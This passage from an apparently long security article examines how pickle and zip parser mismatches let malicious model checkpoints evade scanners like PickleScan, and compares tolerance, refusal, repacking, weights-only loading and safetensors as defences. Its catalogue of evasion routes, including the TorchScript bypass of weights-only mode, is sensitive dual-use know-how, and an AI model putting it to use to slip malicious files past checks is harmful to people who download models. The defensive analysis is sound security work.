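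Comparing imports is not enough to test a scanner that also checks function calls. Fickling would have passed this test despite the OBJ flaw, because it listed the import and missed only the call. The stand-ins should therefore also record when the pickle calls them, and the test should compare those calls too.

Testing several loaders would cover more users. PyTorch, Joblib, NumPy, Keras and NeMo each need their own run, and so does any older version that reads some of the files differently. The files are small and each version only has to load them once, so building the collection is most of the work.

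### How much a clean result proves

If a scanner and a loader agree on 36 million random pickles, which pickle-fuzzer could generate in an hour, a developer could be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about one in 12 million of the pickles that the fuzzer might produce. If they disagreed on a share *p* of those pickles, the chance of seeing no disagreement in *n* files would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*.

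The limit is impressive, but it applies only to the files that the fuzzer tends to make, and an attacker can choose a file that the fuzzer would almost never produce.

*PickleFuzzer* shows that a fuzzer can stop finding mismatches while some remain. Its week-long run found nothing new after the first six minutes. A researcher who spent about 60 hours reading the same three parsers, without seeing the fuzzer's results, also found 14 mismatches, including four that the fuzzer had missed. One of the four, which could help an attacker get past a scanner, involved a very large number that the fuzzer never generated.

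The two searches each found 14 disagreements, ten of them in common, so the formula from the previous section gives a total of 14 × 14 / 10, or about 20. Together the searches found 18, which would leave only about two undiscovered, but the formula tends to underestimate the total. The fuzzer was designed to make only well-formed pickles, so it could not have found a mismatch that depends on a broken stream. The estimate also covers only Python's own parsers, not the code that PickleScan or PyTorch adds to them.

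Any result also applies only to the versions tested (Python 3.13.0 for *PickleFuzzer*). A new version of the loader, or of a library that the scanner uses, can read a file differently. Alpha-Omega (2025), a project that funds open-source security work, lists CVE-2025-8291, in which Python's `zipfile` failed to check a position stored in some zip archives. Adding such a check makes `zipfile` stricter, so after a Python update a scanner may fail to read an archive that it could read before, even if the scanner and PyTorch haven't changed.

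## Should a scanner tolerate a malformed file or refuse it?

When a test turns up a malformed file that a loader accepts but a scanner can't read, the scanner's developer can fix the mismatch in two ways. The scanner can tolerate the defect, reading the file as leniently as the loader does and checking its contents, or it can refuse the file for being malformed, whatever it contains.

The PyTorch file with the bad CRC in Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v2-base-en* had been public for about 20 months when a researcher reported, in June 2025, that PickleScan couldn't scan it. The commit history on Hugging Face lists no change to the file after 20 October 2023. A tolerant scanner would have ignored the checksum and examined the pickle, while one that refused the file would have blocked a model that nobody suspects of being malicious.

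### The case for tolerance

A malicious file with a malformed archive is still dangerous if the loader will run it. A scanner on a public site often can't stop anyone from downloading a file, so it is mainly useful for informing people. Visitors learn much less from a warning that the archive is malformed than from a warning that the model calls `os.system`.

OSV's advisory on the CRC flaw recommends that PickleScan tolerate a bad CRC and keep scanning, "especially if Pytorch is not checking CRC". It also suggests a warning that the archive may be damaged, so a tolerant scanner can still report the defect alongside its findings.

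Tolerance also helps investigators. If a hosting site refuses a malformed model without reading it, its staff don't know whether they have stopped an attack or a bad upload. If the scanner reads the file and finds a reverse shell, they know to check the account's other models.

The drawback of tolerating malformed files is that developers have to match the scanner to every loader, and update it whenever a loader changes. PickleScan's relaxed zip reader, for example, needed a second fix for CRCs. Two loaders can also read the same archive differently, in which case the scanner has to read it both ways.

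### The case for refusal

A scanner that refuses malformed files doesn't have to predict what any loader would do with them. Let C be the set of archives that pass the scanner's strict checks, and let Eᵢ(*f*) be the entries, with their names and contents, that zip reader *i* extracts from an archive *f*. The checks are strict enough if, for every *f* in C and every pair of readers *i* and *j*:

Eᵢ(*f*) = Eⱼ(*f*)

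If the scanner accepts only files that every reader parses the same way, it can extract the entries with any of those readers and get the same result as the loader. The readers can disagree about the files it refuses, because nobody will load them. A developer whose scanner refuses malformed files therefore has to match each loader only on ordinary files, rather than on every strange file a tolerant scanner would accept.

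There is some evidence that refusing malformed files works. Larson reports in *Slippery ZIPs and Sticky Tar-Pits* that `ronomon/zip` had the fewest disagreements of the zip parsers ZipDiff compared. Its developers designed it to reject many ambiguous archives, and accept that some valid ones will fail too.

Refusing malformed files blocks harmless ones with small defects, and it works only if someone can enforce it. A company can enforce it for its own staff, as can a hosting site when people upload files.

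### How uv and `zipfile` disagreed

The best-documented case of refusal comes from PyPI, the site where Python developers publish packages. The packages involved use the same archive format as a PyTorch checkpoint, and one of the two readers is again Python's `zipfile`.

Most popular packages on PyPI come as wheels, which are zip archives ready to install. In 2025, Caleb Brown of Google and Tim Hatch of Netflix reported that pip, the usual Python installer, and uv, a faster installer from Astral, could extract different files from the same wheel.

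uv gets some of its speed from unpacking an archive while it is still downloading. The central directory comes at the end of a zip archive, so uv worked mainly from the local headers, which arrive first. `zipfile` starts from the central directory. Astral describes two ways in which this could lead to different results.

In the first case, an archive contains an entry that has a local header but isn't listed in the central directory. uv would extract the entry, while a reader that follows the central directory would miss it.

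The second involves two zip archives joined in one file. The end record gives the position of the central directory, but Astral found the zip specification unclear about where to measure that position from. uv measured it from the start of the file, and `zipfile` measured it relative to the end record. The two programs could therefore find different central directories and extract different files.

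An attacker could have used either method to publish a wheel that looked harmless to a scanner built on `zipfile` but installed malicious code through uv. The reverse was also possible, and NVD's *CVE-2025-54368 Detail* notes that the attacker could choose which installer to target. Comparing cryptographic hashes wouldn't have helped, because both installers received the same file.

A tolerant scanner would have had to unpack every wheel twice, once as each installer would. Astral chose refusal, and since version 0.8.6 uv has rejected any archive whose local headers are inconsistent with its central directory. It also reads to the end of the archive to check that no second one follows. Neither Astral nor PyPI found evidence that attackers had used the flaw on PyPI.

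### What PyPI rejects

PyPI could have left the problem to Astral, but other installers and scanners have zip readers of their own. PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers*, from August 2025, announced that the site would reject five kinds of archive on upload:

1. Archives with invalid records or framing, the information that marks where each part begins and ends.
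2. Archives that repeat a filename in the local headers or the central directory.
3. Archives whose local headers and central directory list different files.
4. Archives with extra data after the end, or with more than one end record.
5. Archives with wrong values in the locator, a record that helps programs find the end record of a very large archive.

These rules apply whichever installer a person uses, so they also protect people with old versions of uv. Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, gives this as a reason to enforce such rules at the repository. Installers have separate developers with separate plans, and clarifying a packaging standard can take months. If the main public site rejects ambiguous archives, an attacker has to use private package sites, which have fewer users. Astral advises people who use other package sites to check for ambiguous archives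 themselves.

PyPI treated a related problem more leniently. Each wheel contains a RECORD file that lists the wheel's contents. The standard requires installers to stop if the archive contains a file that RECORD doesn't list, but Larson found that no popular installer made this check. PyPI began by emailing the publishers of wheels with mismatches, and planned to reject new ones from 1 February 2026. Larson explains that PyPI gave people six months to correct the mismatches because it saw them more as a failure to follow the standard than as a security flaw.

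### How many honest files would a rule block?

Before introducing the rules, PyPI's staff checked the 15,000 most popular projects. Of these, 13,468 published wheels, and eight of those (about 0.06%) had a problem. Four had a file missing from RECORD, two had a mismatch between RECORD and the zip headers, and two had duplicate files in the headers. The zip rules would have affected at most four projects, or about 0.03%.

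In the same review, Astral counted three packages with zip errors, all apparently innocent. The two counts probably differ because Astral counted individual files and PyPI counted projects.

The survey covers only popular projects, which are more likely to have careful maintainers and current tools. PyPI acknowledges that people have reported more problems in less popular projects. Larson also describes a rise in rejected uploads in the weeks after the rules took effect, but no major disruption to popular packages.

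No one appears to have published an equivalent count for Hugging Face or any other model hub. The survey by Qin and colleagues comes closest, but it counts missing scan results, not malformed archives. Of the 685 files without a result, the latest PickleScan could scan all but about 11. If it could also scan the files that already had results, refusing every file it can't read would block about 0.1% of the total. With ModelScan, which failed on about 209 of the 685, the figure would be at least 2%.

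The share of harmless files that a model hub would refuse therefore depends heavily on the scanner. With a good scanner, it may be close to PyPI's figure. But model files are more varied than wheels, since they include formats that PyTorch stopped writing years ago. A rule requiring correct CRCs would also reject checkpoints that PyTorch saved without them at the user's request.

A hub would also have to decide what to do about old uploads. PyPI applies its rules at upload, when the uploader sees the error and can rebuild the package. The Jina file was nearly two years old when the scan failure was discovered. Its owner could probably fix it by saving the model again, but many older models no longer have a maintainer.

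### Strict readers need maintenance too

uv's later history shows that refusal also takes more than one attempt. The release notes for version 0.8.6, in uv's *Changelog* (2025), warned that the new checks could reject harmless archives. Version 0.8.14 relaxed one of them, allowing more empty bytes at the end of an archive.

Astral also included a setting, with "INSECURE" in its name, that turns the checks off. At first it didn't work for every kind of rejection, and version 0.8.18 extended it to errors about duplicate headers. The setting is for people who need to install a harmless package that uv has rejected. NVD presents it as a way to work around the flaw, which is misleading because turning off the checks brings the flaw back.

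GitLab's *GHSA-pqhf-p39g-3x64* (October 2025) described two more disagreements between uv and other zip readers. uv did not handle comments on central directory entries, because few archives use them, so it could read the text of a comment as part of the archive's structure. And when a filename contained a null byte, which marks the end of text in some programming languages, `zipfile` cut the name off at that point, while uv skipped the file.

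In the notation above, these archives were in C because uv's checks passed them, but the readers still extracted different entries. Version 0.9.6 fixed both flaws. According to a copy of the patch published by the Linux vendor SUSE, uv now refuses filenames that are empty or contain non-printable characters. A comment in the code defines a "safe" name as one that other zip programs are likely to handle the same way.

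Still, fixing uv was simpler than making it match every other reader would have been. Astral only had to make uv stop when it found a null byte in a filename, rather than reproduce what each program does with one.

### Which defects to refuse

A scanner can tolerate some malformed files and refuse others, based on whether the defect could lead two parsers to extract different content.

Some readers stop when a CRC is wrong and others carry on, but all those that carry on get the same bytes. A scanner can therefore check the file despite the wrong CRC, without guessing which bytes the loader will read. The Jina model would get a normal verdict, with a warning that the file may be damaged.

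A file is ambiguous if two entries have the same name, as in Android's master key bug, or if the two descriptions of an entry give different names. An encryption flag on ordinary data is also ambiguous, because some readers will try to decrypt the data and others will ignore the flag. There is little reason for a legitimate checkpoint to contain any of these, so a scanner that refuses them should rarely reject a legitimate file.

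PyPI's five rules mostly follow this line and don't mention CRCs. uv is stricter and rejects archives with wrong CRCs. Astral calls this check a precaution that may not correspond to any actual disagreement between readers. It makes sense for wheels, where wrong CRCs are rare, but on a model hub it would block the Jina file for little benefit.

Any rule about mismatched headers also needs exceptions for differences the zip format allows, such as the zeros that miniz writes in local headers.

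### When the scan fails anyway

Some scans will end in an error whether the scanner is designed to tolerate malformed files or refuse them, so the operator needs a separate rule for errors. For example, PickleScan before version 0.0.23 crashed on zip archives with mismatched names, which kept those files out only if the surrounding system blocked files whose scans failed.

OSV's record for Python packages classifies the CRC flaw as "Improper Handling of Exceptional Conditions", which attributes the flaw to how PickleScan handled the error. That is fair, although PickleScan did report that the scan had failed.

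According to PickleScan's page on PyPI, its exit codes (0 for clean, 1 for infected, 2 for a failed scan) follow those of ClamAV. A calling program can still treat a failed scan as a pass if it blocks files only on code 1, relies on the count of infected files, or searches the output for "FOUND", which PickleScan prints beside a dangerous import, instead of checking the code.

ModelScan returns exit code 4 for usage errors. A misspelt option in a company's script could stop ModelScan from scanning anything, and a script that blocks only on code 1 would then admit every model until someone noticed.

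The safest rule is to admit a file only when the scanner exits with code 0. This also covers failures that the scanner's developers didn't plan for, such as the operating system stopping the scanner because memory has run out. A file in an unsupported format would also stay blocked until someone checked it another way.

JFrog goes further, advising organisations to remove a model immediately and prevent its distribution internally if a scan fails "for any reason". Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives an example of such a rule for Cloudsmith's own product, which can stand between Hugging Face and a company's developers. The rule rejects a model if Hugging Face's scan isn't complete or if its result isn't "SAFE". Because the two conditions are separate, an unfinished scan with no findings wouldn't count as a pass.

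These rules would have protected against most of the published flaws in how PickleScan reads files, because most of those flaws cause errors. But the rules can also block many harmless models. In the survey by Qin and colleagues, a rule like Cloudsmith's might have blocked about 7% of the files because they had no scan result, and the researchers found nothing malicious in any of them. JFrog objects to strict allowlists because they slow developers down and encourage them to switch off security checks. The same objection applies to JFrog's own advice on failed scans.

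An operator can make refusal less disruptive by holding a file instead of deleting it. The operator should first scan it again with the latest version of the scanner, which would have supplied nearly all the missing results in that survey. If the new scan also fails, a second scanner or a person can examine the file. Nobody should load it in the meantime.

### What people see on a hub

On a public hub, the visitor usually has to make this decision, often with little information. Hugging Face starts a scan after every change to a repository and warns visitors if any file is unsafe, but a missing badge can mean the scan is pending or has failed. Scans can take up to a few minutes, so a badge still missing days after an upload probably means something went wrong.

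The warnings are also easy to overlook. Trail of Bits describes the warning for unsafe files as "a little tag" beside the file. Hugging Face says on its pickle scanning page that its checks aren't foolproof and that users are responsible for deciding whether a file is safe.

People who download models from the command line may not see the tags. In *Is there any way to get model scan results*, a Hugging Face forum thread, one such user asks how to get the results before downloading a malicious file. The reply points to an option in Hugging Face's API that adds scan results to a list of files. The option is off by default because it makes more work for the server, which then returns 50 files at a time instead of 1,000.

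A hub could fail closed without deleting anything. When a scan fails, it could show the failure and have its download tool ask for confirmation before fetching the file. Rejecting the upload, as PyPI does, is stricter, but a hub would first need a scanner that rarely fails on legitimate models.

### Repacking the archive

A scanner could also avoid the choice between tolerance and refusal by writing a new archive that contains only what it read. This would take three steps:

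1. The scanner extracts the entries with its own zip reader and examines them.
2. It writes them to a new archive, with one local header and one matching central directory record for each entry, new CRCs and no extra data.
3. The site or company gives users only the new archive.

If *g* is the new archive made from *f*, the aim is:

E_loader(*g*) = E_scanner(*f*)

It no longer matters how PyTorch would have read the original. If the original had two entries named `data.pkl`, the new archive has only the one the scanner examined. At worst, the scanner picked the wrong one and the model doesn't work.

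Repacking seems largely untried as a defence for model files. It copies the pickles unchanged, so it doesn't help when a scanner misreads an opcode. Nested archives would need repacking at every layer. The new archive must also keep what PyTorch requires, such as the version entry and the main folder.

If the Jina file's CRC was wrong because some of its weights were corrupt, repacking the file would hide the damage by giving the corrupt weights a matching CRC. The scanner should therefore record any mismatch before replacing the CRC.

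Repacking also changes the file's cryptographic hash, so a signature on the original no longer matches. Larson describes a partial solution from the Go programming language called DirHash, which hashes each extracted file and combines those hashes with the filenames into a single checksum. Entry order and zip header details don't affect the result, so an original and its repacked copy should have the same checksum. Larson warns that the method can't account for archives that different programs extract differently. For those, the checksum only shows that the copy matches what one program extracts from the original.

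Copying every checkpoint would take a lot of storage, since many run to gigabytes. The software that saves models could avoid this by producing a clean archive. Larson recommends that packaging communities define one standard layout and encourage tools to use it, after which a repository can refuse everything else with little disruption. PyTorch checkpoints are a good candidate for this, because most come from the same few functions.

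### Policies compared

The table shows whether each policy, used alone, would have stopped the main flaws described so far. Tolerance here means accepting every file the loader accepts, and refusal means blocking pickles as well as archives that depart from the normal layout. Repacking applies only to zip archives.

| Flaw | Tolerance | Refusal | Blocking failed scans | Repacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
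| Zip entry with two different names | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altered flag bits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong CRC | Yes | If the rules cover CRCs | Yes | Yes |
| Broken pickle stream | Yes, if the scanner keeps its findings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Import name in the first instruction | Yes | If the rules require a version opcode | Yes | No |
| Magic number from a function call | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
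| Payload in a later pickle | If the scanner reads past the first | No | No | No |
| OBJ call missing from Fickling's program | No | If the rules forbid OBJ | No | No |
| Compressed Joblib file | If the scanner can decompress it | No | If the scanner reports an error | No |
| Plain pickle with a PyTorch extension | Yes | If the name must match the contents | Yes | No |
| Second pickle named `config.p` | If the scanner reads every entry | If the rules allow only standard entries | No | If it leaves out other entries |
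| Polyglot of pickles and a zip archive | If the scanner tries every parser | If the rules forbid data outside the archive | No | Yes |
| Dangerous import missing from a blocklist | No | No | No | No |

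## Can the loader itself do the checking?

Even after repacking, two programs read the pickle and can interpret it differently. If the loader checks each import as it comes up during loading, the pickle is read only once, so S(*f*) and L(*f*) are the same for any file. *SafePickle* (2026) calls this kind of defence "safe-loading" and treats it as separate from scanning.

### How weights-only loading decides

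The most widely available example is PyTorch's weights-only mode. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that it first appeared in PyTorch 1.13 in November 2022. It was off by default. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)* describes the first allowlist, which had basic Python types such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, along with PyTorch's tensors (the arrays that hold a model's weights) and a few related classes.

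With the mode on, `torch.load` uses a restricted unpickler instead of Python's usual one. A comment in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py* notes that its code is based on Python's own. It differs mainly in how it treats imports:

1. It joins the module name and the object name into one full name, such as `collections.OrderedDict`.
2. It looks for that name in the allowlist, which includes any names the user has added.
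3. If the name is there, it puts the listed function or class on the stack and carries on.
4. If the name is missing, it raises an error and the load ends.

A pickle can't make the restricted unpickler import a module. A reference to `os.system` therefore fails before anything can call the function, and an attacker can't run code by naming a module that executes code when imported. The unpickler also limits which types of object a pickle can build, so an attacker can't bypass the allowlist by having an allowed function return an unexpected object and then changing that object's state.

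PyTorch 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 according to *Weekly Project News*, turned the mode on by default. In *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki told developers that a plain state dict (a dictionary of a model's weights) would load as before. A file containing a whole model object would fail, and a file with NumPy arrays would load only after the user added the missing names to the allowlist.

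### Damaged archives and old formats

In the PyTorch 2.6 source code, the zip reader opens the archive, extracts `data.pkl` and passes it straight to the restricted unpickler. Even if the archive has a wrong CRC or two names for the same entry, the unpickler gets the same bytes that an unrestricted load would have run. Such defects don't hide the pickle from the check, because no other program has to find it first.

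The same code shows what happens to the other unusual files from earlier sections:

| File | What `torch.load` does in weights-only mode |
|---|---|
| Zip archive with a wrong CRC or differing names | Extracts `data.pkl` and checks each import |
| Pickle with damage after the payload | Refuses the payload's import before it reaches the damage |
| Magic number from a function call | Refuses the function unless it is on the allowlist |
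| Several pickles in a row | Uses the restricted unpickler for every one it reads |
| PyTorch's old tar format | Refuses the file before extracting any entry |
| TorchScript archive | Refuses the file |

In the last two rows, the loader rejects whole formats. PyTorch could have tried to make the tar code safe, but few people still need it, and the error message explains how to load such a file without the restriction.

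### A route around the check

Before version 2.6, `torch.load` accepted TorchScript archives in weights-only mode. Zhou and Song (2025) describe in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* how they noticed this, studied the TorchScript engine and eventually used it to run their own code. The flaw is CVE-2025-32434.

`torch.load` recognised the archive as TorchScript and handed it to a separate loader that the allowlist did not cover, so the restricted unpickler wasn't at fault. PyTorch still supported this older loading path at the time and deprecated TorchScript only in version 2.10. The flaw resembles a parser differential, since the check was in one interpreter and the file's program ran in another. Checking inside the loader works only if every route through it either applies the check or refuses the file.

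GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025), published on 18 April 2025, lists versions up to 2.5.1 as affected. Version 2.6.0, released eleven weeks earlier, already had the fix, but users on older versions were vulnerable even if they had followed PyTorch's advice and set `weights_only=True` by hand.

### A mistake inside the unpickler

A second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, was in the restricted unpickler. According to PyPA Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the unpickler didn't check that an object was a dictionary before running opcodes that add dictionary items to it, or that the stated size of a block of weights matched the data in the archive. A malicious checkpoint could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. The advisory credits Ji'an Zhou, who also found the TorchScript flaw.

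The unpickler read the instructions correctly but carried out some that it should have refused. This was not a parser differential, because no second parser was involved. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) gives the flaw's publication date as 27 January 2026. Version 2.10.0 is the oldest with both fixes. Some systems get these fixes late. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. One of them is version 2.6.0, which has the new default but not the second fix.

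PyTorch's documentation warns that weights-only mode does not prevent denial-of-service attacks, that memory corruption may still be possible, and that a file can create objects that cause trouble later in the user's own code. The documentation for *torch.load* still includes the warning "Never load data from an untrusted source", directly below a line showing weights-only mode as the default.

The check also doesn't verify the code behind each name on the list. When Pradhan's team replaced `OrderedDict` on the victim's computer, weights-only mode stopped just 39 of 1,000 malicious models. The team suggests checking the Python installation for tampering before loading a model.

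### Libraries that switch it off

A more common weakness is that the mode is turned off. NeMo disables it, and Pradhan and colleagues say that fastai and Ultralytics, two other popular model libraries, need it off.

Kellas and colleagues trace the case of `ner-english-fast`, a model from the text-processing library flair that finds names in English text and has more than a million downloads. Its documentation tells people to load it with a flair function. That function turns off weights-only mode because flair's models use classes that are not on PyTorch's list, and the user never sees the setting. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of the model's imports as suspicious. The researchers found them harmless by reading flair's source code, and a careful user would have to do the same.

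An operator can override such a library by setting PyTorch's environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, which turns on weights-only mode for every call to `torch.load`, even where the library's code turns it off. If the library supplies its own pickle module, `torch.load` stops with an error. Flair's models would no longer load under this setting, but the operator would find out which models depend on unrestricted unpickling.

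A person who loads a model directly has fewer safeguards. The first of two options in PyTorch's error message is to set `weights_only` to `False`, which "will likely succeed". The message includes a warning to do this only with a file from a trusted source, but someone in a hurry to try a model may not check the source.

Weights-only mode also belongs to one function in one library. It has no effect on `joblib.load`, for example.

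### Fickling's two hooks

Fickling can cover more loaders because it changes Python's pickle module. PyPI's *Fickling* describes two ways of doing this.

The general safety check runs Fickling's usual symbolic analysis first, and Python unpickles the file only if Fickling finds nothing wrong. Fickling and Python still read the file separately, even though both do so during the load, which is why the OBJ calls that Fickling dropped from its analysis could run.

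The newer hook is for machine learning models. It replaces Python's unpickler with one that checks each import against an allowlist during loading and raises an exception at the first name not on the list. The same program that would perform the import checks it first, so this hook works on the same principle as weights-only mode.

Trail of Bits chose the names on the list by four criteria. An allowed import must not:

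- run code or lead to code running, in any form;
- read or change the attributes or items of an object;
- import other Python objects or give access to ones already loaded;
- start another round of unpickling, even indirectly.

The last criterion would have blocked the call to `torch.load` in the `config.p` attack. Users can add other names but have to judge them by the same criteria.

A program has to turn the hook on before it imports PyTorch, NumPy or anything else that uses pickle, presumably because a library that already holds a reference to the original unpickler would keep using it. When a library uses the hook, the file's wrapping doesn't matter, because even a pickle inside two archives and a compressed file has to reach the unpickler, where the hook checks it.

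### A separate policy for each library

Each allowlist stays the same for every model. A short list blocks harmless models from unusual libraries, and a long one gives attackers more entries to exploit. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, instead generates a list for each library by analysing that library's source code.

The analysis begins with the class of model that the user expects to load and looks for everything a pickle would need to rebuild it. It keeps two lists, one of names that a pickle may import and a shorter one of functions that it may call. The paper gives a small example, a library whose `Model` class stores its weights in a `Tensor`:

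| Class | What PickleBall finds | Added to permitted imports | Added to permitted calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Model` | An attribute of class `Tensor`, to examine next | `Model` | None |
| `Tensor` | A function, `read_weights_to_tensor`, that rebuilds it | `read_weights_to_tensor` | `read_weights_to_tensor` |

A modified version of Python's pickle module enforces the two lists during loading. If a pickle calls a function that is missing from the second list, PickleBall raises an exception. If it imports a name that is missing from the first, PickleBall substitutes an inert stand-in and raises an exception only if something later uses it. The stand-in is necessary because Python lets a program attach objects to a model that never appear in the library's source code. Twelve flair models contained such objects, mostly records of their training, and still worked normally.

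Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models, 82 of them found on Hugging Face. PickleBall and weights-only mode both stopped all 84. ModelScan missed nine, five of them because of gaps in its blocklist. Writing a PickleBall policy took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it added less than half a millisecond to a typical load.

The policies permit much more than the models need. Models from the `sentence_transformers` library used five imports, but the policy permitted 1,087. The policy was stricter about calls, permitting only 61. An attacker might still combine permitted functions into something harmful. The researchers knew of no such attack but left open whether one is possible.

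PickleBall also has to know the library and the class in advance. Pradhan and colleagues left it out of their tests for this reason, arguing that it can't handle a hub with millions of models. That objection is fair for a hub but weak for a person following a model's instructions, which name the library. The manual work is a bigger obstacle, since PickleBall's developers had to edit the source code of five of their 16 libraries before the tool could analyze it.

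### How many harmless models do these checks block?

The published figures range from 2% to 94%:

| Sample | Defence | Blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 text-generation models (Pradhan and colleagues) | Weights-only mode | 54 | 1.8% |
| The same 3,000 models | Fickling | 2,834 | 94.5% |
| 1,426 repositories with only pickle models (Kellas and colleagues) | Weights-only mode | 219 | 15.4% |
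| 252 models from 16 libraries (Kellas and colleagues) | Weights-only mode | 95 | 37.7% |
| The same 252 models | PickleBall | 51 | 20.2% |

The three samples measure different things. Pradhan's team took the most-liked text-generation models and kept those that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged. Most of these are probably plain state dicts, which the mode was designed to load.

The 1,426 repositories cover every kind of task. Kellas and colleagues began with the 1,500 most popular repositories that had models only in pickle format, and could not download or analyse 74 of them. (Pradhan's team quotes the total as 1,496, apparently by mistake.) Kellas's team counted a repository as blocked if any one of its models used a name outside PyTorch's list, which raises the figure. They also compared names without loading the models and did not check that every repository was harmless.

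The 252 models came from libraries that the researchers picked because they define model classes of their own. Nearly everything depends on four of those libraries:

| Library | Models | Loaded in weights-only mode | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (Ultralytics) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| The other 12 | 157 | 157 | 155 |

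Weights-only mode loaded every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four. The 37.7% failure rate is therefore the share of the sample that came from those four, and a sample with fewer image-recognition models would have given a lower rate. A company that uses only state dicts should expect a rate close to Pradhan's, while one that relies on Ultralytics can expect all of its pickle models to fail.

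PickleBall's 20% has a similar explanation. The two YOLO libraries account for 44 of its 51 failures, mostly because their models refer to the same class by different names, such as `models.common.Conv` for `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. A better analysis could probably fix that.

Fickling's 94.5% differs sharply from Trail of Bits' own result, in which 99% of clean files passed, almost certainly because the two tests used different parts of Fickling. Pradhan's team called Fickling's safety analysis function, which belongs to the general check. That check treats Python's standard library as safe, but nearly every PyTorch checkpoint imports something from PyTorch. Trail of Bits tested the allowlist for machine learning models. Its 99% may be somewhat too high, because both the allowlist and the clean test files came from public Hugging Face repositories, but it is the relevant figure for anyone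 considering the hook.

### A format with nothing to run

A model's weights are only numbers, so a file format for them doesn't need to contain instructions. Hugging Face released such a format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the length of the header, the header, and the data. The header is JSON text that gives each tensor's name, number type and shape, and the positions where its data starts and ends.

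The format also leaves very little room for two readings. Suppose that a file has *k* tensors in order of position, that tensor *i* runs from *aᵢ* to *bᵢ*, and that the data is *n* bytes long. A valid file must satisfy:

a₁ = 0,  aᵢ₊₁ = bᵢ,  bₖ = n

Each tensor begins where the previous one ends, and the last one runs to the end of the file. For example, two tensors of 16 and 8 bytes must fill positions 0 to 16 and 16 to 24 of a 24-byte block.

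The rule about gaps matters because of polyglot files, which are valid in more than one format. Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library in 2023 and found that missing checks made such files possible. The developers added the checks. The audit found no way for a file to run code, and Kellas and colleagues write that the format is considered secure after independent audits.

Safetensors files can still be ambiguous. The format forbids duplicate names, but JSON parsers handle them differently, and a carelessly written parser might not enforce the rule. Two programs could then load different weights from the same file, and a user could get the wrong model. Someone could also store arbitrary bytes as a tensor, since any bytes are valid numbers. Neither problem makes a safetensors loader run code, which is the format's main advantage over pickle.

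### Converting the old files

Converting a model from pickle to safetensors requires reading the pickle, so the converter is also a loader. If it unpickles without restrictions, code in a malicious checkpoint runs on the computer doing the conversion. On a service that converts uploads from strangers, that computer may also have access to other people's models.

The converter should therefore run in an isolated environment and use weights-only mode with a current version of PyTorch. This works for a state dict. If weights-only mode rejects a model, such as one from flair, somebody has to review the extra imports first. Safetensors also can't store the library's own objects, so the converter must extract the weights and the library must be able to rebuild the rest from a configuration file.

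Converting a model to safetensors also doesn't remove the original pickle file. Kellas and colleagues found that owners often keep the pickle for older software, and that repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion monthly downloads in March 2025. If a user's software loads the pickle, the safer copy doesn't protect them. People also keep publishing new pickles. For example, some people who adapt a language model release the weights as safetensors but include a small pickle file with their training settings.

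### What scanners still have to do

About 45% of the popular repositories that Kellas and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 contained pickle models. For people who use a PyTorch version older than 2.6, call Joblib, or use a library that turns off weights-only mode, the scan may be the only check before the pickle runs.

A hub could make that job smaller by loading each PyTorch upload in weights-only mode, in an isolated container, and showing the result beside the file. If the model loads, visitors would know they have no reason to turn the restriction off. The hub could then focus its scanning on the models that fail, which need the most scrutiny because their users will have to add names to the allowlist or remove the restriction. The scanner should list the names that caused the failure and the library they belong to, which would help distinguish a flair model that imports flair's classes,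 which is normal, from a text-generation model that imports `subprocess` and should not be on the site.
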